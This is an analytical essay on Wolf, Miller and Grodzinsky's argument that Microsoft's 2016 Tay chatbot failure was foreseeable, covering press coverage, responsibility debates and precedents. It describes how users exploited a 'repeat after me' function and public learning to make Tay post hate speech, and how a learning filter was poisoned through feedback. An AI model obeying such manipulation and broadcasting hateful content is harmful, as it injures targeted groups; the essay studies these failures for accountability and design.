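# Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky's argument that the failure of Microsoft's Tay was foreseeable

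## What happened to Tay and how the story was told

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that Microsoft should have foreseen this failure. They held that developers whose software learns from the public carry an additional burden of care, meaning a greater duty to prevent harm than developers of ordinary software have.

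Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky are computer ethicists at American universities. Their paper appeared in September 2017 in *ACM SIGCAS Computers and Society* 47(3), and the *ORBIT Journal* published a version of it the next month. Their explanation competes with two better-known ones. Microsoft said that it had tested Tay carefully and that outsiders had attacked it. The popular explanation, here called the rogue-bot story, is that Tay turned hateful, or that internet trolls (people who provoke others online for fun) made it hateful.

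### Chatbots and learning

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person. One of the earliest was Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s as a parody of a psychotherapist. According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), the program found the most important keywords in a message, defined the context around them and picked a rule for rephrasing the message as a reply. Eliza could not learn from its conversations, so one person's insults did not change how it replied to the next.

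Many later chatbots get their replies from machine learning. Developers collect a large body of text, such as public conversations on social media, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it produces replies like those in the collection. If all of this happens before release, the developers can choose the examples, throw out the ones they dislike and test the finished program in private. If the program keeps learning after release, its new examples are whatever the public types, which the developers have not screened.

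Wolf and colleagues use the term "learning software" for any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. This excludes a chatbot that learned everything beforehand and then stays fixed. By Microsoft's description, Tay met the definition. The company's website said that it had built the bot from public data which it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", a phrase quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). A writing staff that included improvisational comedians supplied more material, and Microsoft expected Tay to learn more from conversations with the public.

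### From launch to withdrawal

Microsoft launched Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Its research division and the team behind its search engine, Bing, had built the bot to study what the company called "conversational understanding", and people could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Tay was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. It wrote in their slang, told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie and commented on selfies that people sent.

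Microsoft advertised Tay's ability to learn from conversation. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) records the claim on Tay's website that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The bot's Twitter profile carried nearly the same line, which Scherer (2016) quoted in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* and answered with "Or not." Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had made the same promise in a pre-release interview featured in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

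Tay's first tweet that morning read "hellooooooo world!!!" Within hours the bot was posting tweets that denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer already targeted in Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Users had dictated some, but not all, of the offensive tweets through a "repeat after me" function. Just past midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep. By Neff and Nagy's count, Microsoft took the bot offline about 16 hours after it had started talking to people.

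The Verge found that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets in that time, or roughly 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 on the account at the end of April. Microsoft had spent hours deleting the worst tweets in the meantime, which may explain the gap.

Tay came back online once, on 30 March, and began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. It flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before the messages stopped and the account went private. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported Microsoft's explanation that it had put Tay online by accident during testing. Tay also posted one tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but Meyer saw no return of the first day's racism and misogyny.

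### Microsoft's explanation

Within two days, Microsoft shifted the emphasis of its explanation from how the software worked to how people had used it. In its first statement, on 24 March, it described the tweets largely as a side effect of learning. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company wrote, adding that the responses reflected how some people were interacting with the bot. In a second statement, carried by DW, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". When The Daily Dot asked whether engineers had anticipated this kind of behaviour, Microsoft declined to say.

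Microsoft gave its fullest account on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research. Lee apologised for the tweets and explained how the company had come to release Tay. About 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and the company wanted to know whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture. Lee said that while developing Tay, the team had put in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it wanted many more people to talk to the bot, and Twitter seemed the logical place to find them.

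Then, in Lee's words, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee did not describe the vulnerability, as The Washington Post pointed out at the time. The omission matters because a flaw that any tester could have found in five minutes would reflect on the company very differently from one deep in the learning process, and readers cannot tell from the post which kind Lee meant.

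The word "coordinated" is also questionable. Reason (2016) allowed that some of the culprits might have worked together but quoted a Twitter user's reply that "it doesn't take coordination" for people to post silly things at a chatbot. There was some organisation. BuzzFeed News reported that word of Tay spread on 4chan and 8chan, two message boards known for provocation, and Neff and Nagy cite a report that users there shared screenshots and explained how to make the bot repeat things. But BuzzFeed News also described people noticing that Tay would say almost anything, and more and more others joining in. That sounds more like a joke spreading than a planned operation, and "attack" is a strong word for it.

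Lee wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". This admission covers only the failure to foresee one possibility, not the decision to let strangers on Twitter teach a bot in public. Lee went on to defend public testing as necessary for good AI development.

### Two forms of the rogue-bot story

The press told a livelier story, and told it in two forms that do not sit well together.

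In one version of the story, Tay turned evil. Scherer asked in a subtitle who is responsible "when a machine learns to be evil". Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), whose headline continued "Until it Turned into a Racist", opened with the claim that the bot "quickly turned to the dark side". MIT Technology Review headlined an article "Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot".

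In the other form of the story, Tay was innocent and people were to blame. The Verge began its report by saying that Twitter took less than a day to "corrupt an innocent AI chatbot". Headlines in The Washington Post and BuzzFeed News attributed the corruption to trolls or the internet at large. Writing for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, Segal (2016) blamed "the Internet's dark forces" in *What Tay Taught Us When Internet Taught Her Hate Speech*.

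Some reports attributed what happened both to trolls and to Tay itself. The headline of NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) blamed trolls, but the presenter introduced the item by saying that Tay had "developed a mind of her own - sort of" and had become "a hateful racist monster".

Ordinary Twitter users divided along the same line, with some seeing Tay as a victim and others as a threat. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, then compared notes to catch each other's blind spots. People who saw Tay as a victim wrote that the bot had held up a mirror to society, or that a child raised by Twitter was bound to turn out badly. People who saw it as a threat brought up the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets fell under each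 theme, so their work does not show which reaction was more common. The first reading rests on powerful humans with weak morals and the second on runaway technology, and in their view neither helps to explain what a program like Tay does among people.

Both forms of the story treat Tay as a character with a moral history, either bad from the start or good until others spoiled it. They are at all plausible only because Tay learned after release, and a thing that changes can, loosely speaking, go bad or be led astray. But both stories give little attention to the fact that somebody decided the program should change in response to strangers. Wolf and colleagues put that decision at the centre of the episode.

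Some journalists criticized Microsoft within the first two days, though usually some way below the headline. Segal thought that Microsoft "should have probably anticipated the problems", and Ingram reported an outside expert's view that the company could have taken several simple precautions.

People still tell the story of Tay as one about an evil machine. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations and cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* said that Microsoft had once "made an AI so evil it had to be erased (twice)" and compared Tay to a horror-film villain who keeps coming back.

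The record does not support the article's "twice", since on 30 March Microsoft shut down a bot that it had switched on by mistake and that was stuck in a loop. The article's different treatment of the two companies is more telling. For Grok, it repeats xAI's explanation that an employee made an unauthorised change, and concludes that the offensive comments came from "in-house meddling". It points to no such employee in Tay's case, saying instead that the bot learned from Twitter users, adopted extremist "opinions" and "devolved", and it mentions Microsoft mainly for shutting the bot down.

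### Whom the press blamed

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) gives more systematic evidence of the coverage than selected headlines can. It analyses 56 news stories about Tay, in Spanish and English, from 13 digital outlets. Three coders used a standard scheme from media research to record whether each story focused on conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality or responsibility. They also recorded what each story gave as the cause, whom it held responsible and whom it presented as harmed. Their agreement was high, at 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

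Half of the stories dwelt mainly on responsibility, and none on morality, which is odd for an episode about a program praising Hitler. The more specific results were these:

| What the story presented | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Twitter users as responsible | 40% |
| Microsoft as responsible | 17% |
| An orchestrated attack as the cause | about a third |
| The interaction of people and software as the cause | 18% |
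| A failure of the machine-learning code as the cause | 14% |
| Tay as a human being or "baby robot" whom abusers had harmed | 33% |
| The groups that Tay's messages targeted as harmed | 12% |

The last two rows show that stories presenting the chatbot as an injured party outnumbered, by nearly three to one, those presenting black people, Jews, women and the other people whom the messages insulted as the injured parties. Portraying the bot as innocent seems to have done harm beyond misplacing the blame, because it directed sympathy to a program.

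These figures come from a small sample, and the gap between blaming users and blaming Microsoft is about 13 stories. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues started with a ranking of Spain's most-read digital newspapers and added international and technology titles that were standard references there, so the results reflect what a reader in Spain was likely to see. The sample includes little American coverage, although much of the story began in the American press.

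The dates are a worse problem. The authors say they sampled stories from April to November 2016, but the launch, the withdrawal, Lee's apology and the accidental return all happened in March. If those dates are right, the sample leaves out the first week of reporting, including every headline from 2016 quoted above. The dates may be a slip, since the paper has other errors. The authors put the launch on a Saturday, describe the accidental return as the launch of a renewed version that behaved even worse, and list seven outlets in Spanish and six in English after saying there were six in Spanish and seven in English. Either way, the percentages are better evidence of a tendency than of its exact size.

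Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues attribute the tendency to the press adopting Microsoft's own account. They point out that the orchestrated attack in so many stories is Lee's "coordinated attack", and that 21% of the stories repeated remarks on the future of AI from a speech by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's annual conference. The borrowing from Nadella is hard to dispute. The attack is weaker evidence, because reporters could read the message boards themselves, and some did. But they could not learn from the boards what Microsoft had known or tested before the launch, and for that they had little to rely on except Lee's post.

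## Why the authors say the failure could be foreseen

Wolf and colleagues rest their case mainly on how learning software works, and less on anything peculiar to Microsoft. They do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers of ordinary software test it in-house against a specification and release it when it comes close enough. After that the code stays the same until they change it. When users report an error, somebody on the team understands the code well enough to trace the cause and fix it.
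2. Learning software goes on changing while people use it, in response to what they type and how they react to its output.
3. It typically includes a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical settings that it adjusts as it learns. Even its developers may not know which settings produced a given reply.
4. So developers cannot be confident of how the software will behave after release, however competent they are.
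5. Where the public supplies the input, the public can change the software for the worse. Learning software "always has this sort of vulnerability".
6. Developers should therefore expect behaviour they did not plan for, and reduce the risk before release.

This is why the authors give Microsoft little credit for withdrawing Tay within a day. They call that "reactive, not proactive".

The paper conflates the opacity of neural networks with change after release, though a system can have either without the other. A network that stops learning at release is just as opaque as one that continues, but strangers cannot retrain it. A very simple bot might store phrases that users type and post them later. Its developers could read everything it had stored and still not know what somebody would type tomorrow. The danger from the public therefore depends on change after release and hardly at all on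 opacity. This helps the argument, which would hold even if researchers learned to explain what neural networks do. Wolf and colleagues mention early work in that direction.

They add that Tay could not judge the credibility of the people talking to it and so "was easily led to take on their antisocial rhetoric". They cite research on how Twitter users judge a source, partly by its style of communication. A bot that evaluated the people talking to it might have avoided the problem.

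"Credibility" is an awkward word here, since a troll's tweet praising Hitler is not a report that Tay should have checked for accuracy. Tay had no way to recognize that a stranger might be joking, provoking it or setting a trap. But if the authors are right about this, hostile users had as much influence over the bot as friendly ones, which made it more vulnerable than the general argument implies.

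### Warnings from 2008 and 2011

The three authors had been writing about this danger for years. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether an artificial agent (a program or robot that acts without step-by-step human control) could rewrite itself so thoroughly that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They were replying to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

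Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky pictured an agent as controlled by a table and asked who can change the table. If nothing can change it, the agent is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility. If the agent can rewrite all of it, and can also learn and form something like intentions, the designer still "retains strong moral responsibility". They held that buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys an agent, such as "a bot on the Internet", share the responsibility. They did not accept ignorance of how the agent would eventually behave as a defence, and called that ignorance "itself an ethical lapse".

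Three years later, in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) considered when people should trust such agents. Some developers were letting agents modify their own programs to make them more human-like. The authors thought the gains too small to justify the "enormous risks" and said they preferred agents to be "boringly predictable". They also argued that self-modification makes testing unmanageable, because a developer can test only the program as it is at the time. This argument is directly relevant to Lee's statement that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay.

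Both papers predate Tay, so their warnings are not hindsight. But they apply to a whole class of software, including learning bots that never cause trouble. A Microsoft engineer who had read both in 2015 would have had good reason to expect surprises from Tay, but little reason to expect racist ones in particular.

### From "some surprise" to this failure

Wolf and colleagues allow that Microsoft's team may not have foreseen this particular risk, but say it should still have expected Tay to do something unplanned. That claim alone is too weak to support the title *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. A bot can also surprise its developers by being dull or talking nonsense, and Microsoft would not have withdrawn Tay within a day for either.

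A failure is foreseeable in kind if developers can tell that some failure of that type is likely, and foreseeable in detail if they can tell exactly which one will occur and how. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit can foresee that somebody will fall without knowing who or on which step, and we still blame the landlord. Lee's admission of an oversight "for this specific attack" concerns foreseeability in detail. The authors' argument requires only that the failure was foreseeable in kind, meaning developers could tell that users were likely to get the bot to post hateful messages.

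Even that conclusion doesn't follow from the nature of learning software alone. The argument also needs the premise that enough strangers on Twitter would try to make a company's chatbot say vile things. The authors say that social media makes their old concerns more pressing, but they offer little evidence about how its users treat bots, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### The hindsight objection

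People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In early 2016 a developer could have listed dozens of ways for a chatbot aimed at young adults to go wrong, such as leaking private information, giving dangerous advice to someone in distress or libelling a celebrity. Critics writing after 24 March only had to pick the one that had happened.

Microsoft had also been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, and Fortune (2016) reported that 15 million of the bot's 40 million users were chatting with it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that users turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, and often told it that they loved it. Few companies have two years of experience with millions of users before they launch a similar product in another country. Given this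 experience and the filtering, user studies and stress tests that Lee described, Microsoft seems to have had decent grounds for confidence and then bad luck.

Lee made a broader claim as well. Nobody, in Lee's view, can fully predict how people will misuse an AI system without learning from mistakes, and developers have to do that learning with many people and often in public. ZDNet's *The Lesson of Microsoft's Tay* took a similar line, noting that technology companies have a poor record of predicting what customers will do with their products and that the surprises are sometimes welcome. If developers had to foresee every misuse before release, they could never release a learning chatbot at all. (The 2011 paper comes close to accepting that consequence.)

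This is a serious objection, but the evidence from XiaoIce is weaker than its size suggests. Peter Bright of Ars Technica pointed out that Chinese censors police social media and that users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. Nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the censors would delete the messages. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* adds that XiaoIce's own team had screened out objectionable material. Bright presented the censorship explanation as an intuition, and nobody seems to have tested it. Even without a test, Microsoft could not assume the Chinese results would hold elsewhere, because it had launched Tay to learn how such a bot would fare in a different culture.

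Lee is right that full prediction is impossible, but Wolf and colleagues ask developers only to expect some sort of trouble and prepare for it. Even ZDNet, which defended experiments, advised companies to think of the worst that could happen, have testers look for something worse, reduce the danger and only then experiment.

Microsoft's own list of precautions is the strongest evidence against the hindsight objection. Developers do not put "a lot of filtering" on a chatbot unless they think it might say something unacceptable. Wolf and colleagues read Lee's post this way and conclude that Microsoft was "well aware that harmful consequences might occur". I think their reading is essentially right, but it also creates a problem for their argument.

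If Microsoft foresaw this kind of failure and took steps against it, then it did broadly what Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky say developers should do, and they can only object that it did too little. But no one can work out how much would have been enough from the general nature of learning software.

### Cases from before March 2016

Wolf and colleagues offer only one precedent, and it is doubtful. Google released Google Photos in May 2015, and by the start of July the press was reporting that it had labelled photos of black people as "gorillas". The authors say that the software "learned" from users how to label photos, and they treat this error and Tay's tweets as symptoms of the same problem.

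They do not show that users taught the software this label, and the error could have arisen without users. An image-recognition program can learn its categories before release from labelled photographs. If these include too few black faces, the program may misclassify such faces from its first day. That explanation seems likelier, since the service was only weeks old and the authors mention no campaign by users to mislabel pictures, though they give too little detail to settle the question. If it is correct, the case shows only that software can fail badly without attackers. It is safer to leave Google Photos out of the argument about Tay.

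A Coca-Cola campaign is a much closer parallel. In February 2015 the company asked people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, and its automated account turned the text of those tweets into pictures of cheerful things. The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) reports that staff at the media company Gawker noticed the account had republished a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a dog. Adam Pash, who ran Gawker's editorial labs, then built a bot that fed the account lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. For a couple of hours Coca-Cola broadcast them in shapes that included a smiling banana and a cat playing the drums. The company suspended the campaign and complained that Gawker's bot was an example of the negativity it had wanted to address. Three months earlier, pranksters had tricked an automated account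 belonging to the New England Patriots, an American football team, into tweeting a racial slur.

These bots republished what strangers typed and learned nothing from it, so they are not evidence that learning is dangerous. They do support the missing premise about people, because they show that Twitter users will try to make a company's bot post Nazi material and that one determined person can succeed. The Guardian also quoted a leaked memo in which Dick Costolo, then Twitter's chief executive, wrote, "We suck at dealing with abuse and trolls on the platform". That admission was public a year before Microsoft let Twitter users train Tay.

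IBM's experience with Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, resembles Tay's more closely in how the machine learned, but less closely in that nobody set out to corrupt it. Lev-Ram (2013) reports in *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* that the IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach Watson informal English from Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and answered one researcher's question with the word "bullshit". The researchers found the problem in their own tests, and Brown's team of 35 built a filter and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory. Still, a large technology company had discovered, and a business magazine had reported, that a machine trained on the public's language will pick up the parts its makers do not want.

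People who made Twitter bots as a hobby or an art had already built a tool to block offensive words. Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, released a free filter for racist, sexist and ableist words that any programmer could add to a bot. Kazemi warned that a bot using found text might say something highly inappropriate, and made the filter so cautious that it rejected any word containing a slur, even "homogenous" and "Pakistan".

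Kazemi also admitted that no filter is perfect, and later ran into the limits of word filters. *Transphobic joke detection* (Kazemi, 2015) describes a bot that swapped the subjects of two news headlines and occasionally produced a joke about a man in a dress without using an offensive word. Holocaust denial can also be expressed without slurs, so a word list alone would not have prevented Tay's failure.

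Based on these earlier cases, this kind of failure was foreseeable well before Microsoft launched Tay. The risks of learning bots and of hostile crowds were both public knowledge, although none of the earlier cases combined the two and Microsoft was the first of these companies to face them together.

### What critics said afterwards

The critics in March 2016 already knew that Tay had failed, so their claims that the failure was obvious deserve somewhat less weight. Their comments are more useful for judging whether Microsoft did enough, because several of them ran or tested bots and could describe the precautions they routinely took.

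The day after the launch, Caroline Sinders, a researcher who worked on chatbots, wrote in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) that if users can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". Sinders argued that people test machines to find where they break, and that Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women. Microsoft had apparently given Tay prepared responses about Eric Garner, a black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, but none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. If so, the company had thought of preparing responses on sensitive topics and was able to do it, but covered too few topics.

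Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, said in a tweet that Ingram reproduced that designers who were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested blocking certain terms, narrowing the range of replies, or having people moderate the bot for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, Azhar described nearly two decades of users testing the limits of systems that take public input, from a hijacked magazine poll to the public vote to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface.

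Sarah Jeong of Motherboard interviewed several bot makers for an article published on 25 March, and Rosenberg (2016) reprinted some of their answers in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* Kazemi said that Microsoft should have run a million iterations of Tay in a day, read as many as possible and changed the design to remove whatever it disliked. This would have exposed faults that Tay had at launch, but not any that it later acquired from users. Another maker, thricedotted, said Microsoft had put in "absolutely no safeguards", which is an exaggeration if Lee's account of the filtering is even roughly true. Parker Higgins, whom Model View Culture quotes from the same article, said that stopping a bot from using slurs takes one more line of code. That is fair about slurs, but it doesn't address the harder problem.

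Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran an image-making bot, was less severe. He told Popular Science, in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, that people could get most reply bots to produce incendiary tweets and that the owners could not control it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Microsoft was unusually incompetent, but it doesn't show that the failure was unforeseeable, since anyone building a reply bot should expect a weakness that most reply bots share.

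In the passages of Jeong's article that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, a bot maker named Dubbin describes running Olivia Taters, a bot with the persona of a teenager. The bot replied only to people who had chosen to follow it, but it still produced offensive tweets that got past Dubbin's filters. Each time, Dubbin deleted the tweet by hand and adjusted the filter again. That takes constant effort even for a small bot, and nobody could have done it for one that posted as fast as Tay. Dubbin was astonished that anyone would let a bot tweet that fast and not expect to regret it.

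## What the authors say developers owe the public

Wolf and colleagues argue that developers who release software without knowing how it will behave must answer for what it does. They need this claim to show that Tay's developers were at fault, because a failure can be foreseeable without being anybody's fault. They adapt the legal proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse into a maxim for learning software, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and they call the release of Tay "ethically unacceptable and reckless".

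The proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse fits awkwardly here. Courts reject that excuse partly because people can look up the law, but nobody can look up what a learning bot will say next week. The word "reckless" explains the argument better. We blame someone who drops bricks off a roof without looking because they knew they didn't know whether anybody was below. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would change through conversation, so it also knew that it didn't know what Tay would become.

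The maxim could mean that developers answer for everything their software does, however careful they were, or only that they can't use ignorance to defend carelessness. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky leaned towards the second, milder reading in a later paper, *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (2019). There they discuss moral luck, the fact that we judge people partly on outcomes they could not control. They argue that luck never excuses a failure to study the possible consequences, but accept that precautions support a developer's claim to have acted responsibly. The milder reading is easier to defend, but it requires them to show that Microsoft was careless.

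### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the same unpredictability but reached the opposite conclusion. Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. On this view, it is usually easy to assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Similarly, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

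Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and Matthias counts them as part of the design. He concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust and that there is nobody else to blame.

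The disagreement is largely about which act to judge. Matthias asks who is responsible for what the machine did at a particular moment, while Wolf and colleagues ask who is responsible for putting it into use. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators in his example without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Wolf and colleagues' whole case against Microsoft concerns this responsibility for releasing a product.

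Matthias also relies on two premises that are doubtful for Tay. The first is that society needs learning machines because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. Tay was a chatbot that shared horoscopes, which society could do without. The second is that human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, as with a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in a region without a pathologist. Microsoft had plenty of people who could check Tay's tweets for offensive content such as praise of Hitler.

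A responsibility gap could still remain where a developer took every reasonable precaution and the software did something bizarre anyway. On the mild reading of the maxim, perhaps nobody is to blame for that. But this gap is much smaller than the one Matthias describes, and it covers only companies that took those precautions.

In the radio commentary *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?*, Gunkel noticed something similar in Microsoft's apology. The company took responsibility for failing to anticipate the outcome but still presented the hate speech as Tay's fault. Gunkel worried that people had begun to accept "the computer did it" as an explanation.

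### The charges against Microsoft

Wolf and colleagues mainly fault Microsoft for not watching Tay closely enough. They call human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard, and say that with it the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets. The attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded and would probably have given up. Monitoring only works this way if somebody reads each tweet before it goes out, because by the time staff delete a published tweet, people have taken screenshots.

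They also object that Microsoft withdrew Tay in reaction to events. They ask whether the company was responding to the tweets or to the public outcry, and whether it left Tay running as long as it could to keep learning. These are fair questions, but the authors have no evidence to answer them, and a company acting in good faith could have followed the same timeline.

The authors also criticize how Microsoft conducted research on people. Microsoft called Tay an experiment, and a university would have sent such an experiment to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research treats its subjects properly. The authors think a board would probably have objected to Tay's unpredictable replies. They say Microsoft should have used volunteers in a controlled setting, with an expert in human-subjects research on the team. American law required little of this from companies.

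The comparison with a review board is strongest for bystanders who had not agreed to take part, such as Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted, and the groups whose murder it endorsed. Microsoft could answer that everyone who tweeted at Tay chose to do so, but that defense doesn't cover these bystanders.

The authors' last charge is implicit deception. Tay's account said that it was a bot, but its profile picture showed a young white woman, and Twitter attached that picture to every tweet. In earlier work they had argued that developers should treat deception as wrong by default and justify each exception. This seems to be their weakest complaint. The profile, as quoted by Scherer, described Tay as "Microsoft's AI fam". The people who set out to corrupt Tay did so because they knew it was a machine, and a picture of a robot would not have stopped them.

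### Distributed morality and the four imperatives

Wolf and colleagues explain what developers should do instead by borrowing from Luciano Floridi, whose views on computers as moral agents they had disputed in 2008. Floridi's idea of distributed morality is that good or bad outcomes can arise from many agents' actions, most of which are morally neutral on their own. For example, an engineer gives a bot the ability to repeat phrases, a manager picks Twitter for the launch, and a user tests the bot with a silly sentence and tells a friend that it worked. None of them has done anything terrible, but together they have made it easy for somebody else to broadcast Nazi slogans from a Microsoft account.

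Floridi's remedy is to build infra-ethics, his term for expectations, attitudes and practices that make good actions easier. It includes "moral aggregators", which combine small good actions so that they add up, and "moral fragmenters", such as spam filters, which isolate small bad actions to keep them from accumulating.

Floridi warned that when many people each contribute a little to a result, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He later proposed a method for avoiding this, which traces a harm back through the network of agents who contributed to it and assigns each a share of responsibility, whatever they intended. In their 2019 paper, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky extended the method so that responsibility can pass back through a finished piece of software to the people who wrote it.

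The authors name five features that affect how much responsibility for the use of software passes back to its developers: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much its developers know about or control its future users, and how specialised it is. By these measures, someone who writes the program that runs a touch screen has little responsibility for what people do with their phones. The authors judge that all five features increase the responsibility of Tay's developers, but their reasoning about data is strained. They count Tay's data as sensitive because its tweets offended people, which is a different sense of "sensitive" from the one they apply to private information.

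The 2017 paper had already turned distributed morality into four imperatives:

1. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it encourages good contributions and isolates bad ones.
2. Governments should protect the public with better law and regulation, including something like review boards for all learning software that interacts with the public.
3. Developers should be exceptionally open and humble about what they do not know about their software. A review board needs this information most of all.
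4. Developers should do more testing and filtering, add more safety features and allow longer lead times than they would for ordinary software.

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky support regulation by citing a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to tell a white tractor-trailer from the sky. Unlike the Tesla driver, the truck driver had not chosen to use the system. As they acknowledge, Autopilot was not learning software, so the example supports oversight of public experiments in general.

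The demand for more testing fits poorly with the rest of their argument. In 2011 they pointed out that a developer can test self-modifying software only as it is at the time. A longer test before release would have found faults that Tay already had, but it could not show what Tay would be like after a week on Twitter. If they are right about learning software, the most important precautions come after release: monitoring the software, limiting what it can learn, and being able to undo what it has learned. The authors do call closer monitoring an "ethical imperative" elsewhere in the paper, but it is not one of the four.

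They also don't specify how much testing and filtering developers should do. Lee could say that Microsoft had done a lot of both, and a developer asked only to do "more" would not know when to stop.

### Candid as a model

Wolf and colleagues give Candid, a social media app, as an example of a better approach. Its software learned to classify users' posts as positive or negative and scored each one, and the app withheld posts whose scores passed a cut-off. They argue that this achieved "the same sort of goals as Tay" with less risk, because the software never spoke to the public. A mistake harmed only the person who wrote the post, who could reword it. They suggest adding an appeal process so that developers could use borderline cases to guide the learning.

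Candid is a good example of a fragmenter but a poor substitute for Tay. It avoided Tay's main risk because it sorted hostile posts from friendly ones instead of holding conversations, and software doesn't learn to converse by sorting posts.

Users can also corrupt a filter that learns from them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, illustrates this with an invented product, Blocker Plus, in its *Case Study* on malicious inputs. Blocker Plus filters the internet for schools and libraries and keeps learning from its users' feedback. Activist groups exploit the feedback until the filter starts blocking pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. The company finds no easy way to correct the model, so it bans the activists' accounts and leaves the damaged filter running. Candid's software could in principle have gone wrong in the same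 way, harming everyone whose posts it suppressed and everyone who might have read them.

### Could people have read every tweet?

The charge about monitoring is the easiest to check, because we know roughly how much Tay wrote. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) puts the total at more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Suppose that a reviewer needs ten seconds to read a tweet and approve or reject it:

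- 96,000 tweets × 10 seconds = 960,000 seconds, or about 267 hours of reading.
- 267 hours ÷ 16 hours = about 17 reviewers working at any one time.

With eight-hour shifts, that is about 34 people, plus a few more to cover breaks. Microsoft could easily have afforded this for a day. So Matthias's point that supervision is sometimes uneconomic does not excuse the company here.

But the calculation leaves out delay. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, and 17 reviewers could clear 102, so they would have had almost no spare capacity. If Tay had written 150 a minute for an hour, the backlog would have reached nearly 2,900 tweets, and the last would have waited about 28 minutes, too long for a bot whose appeal was quick conversation.

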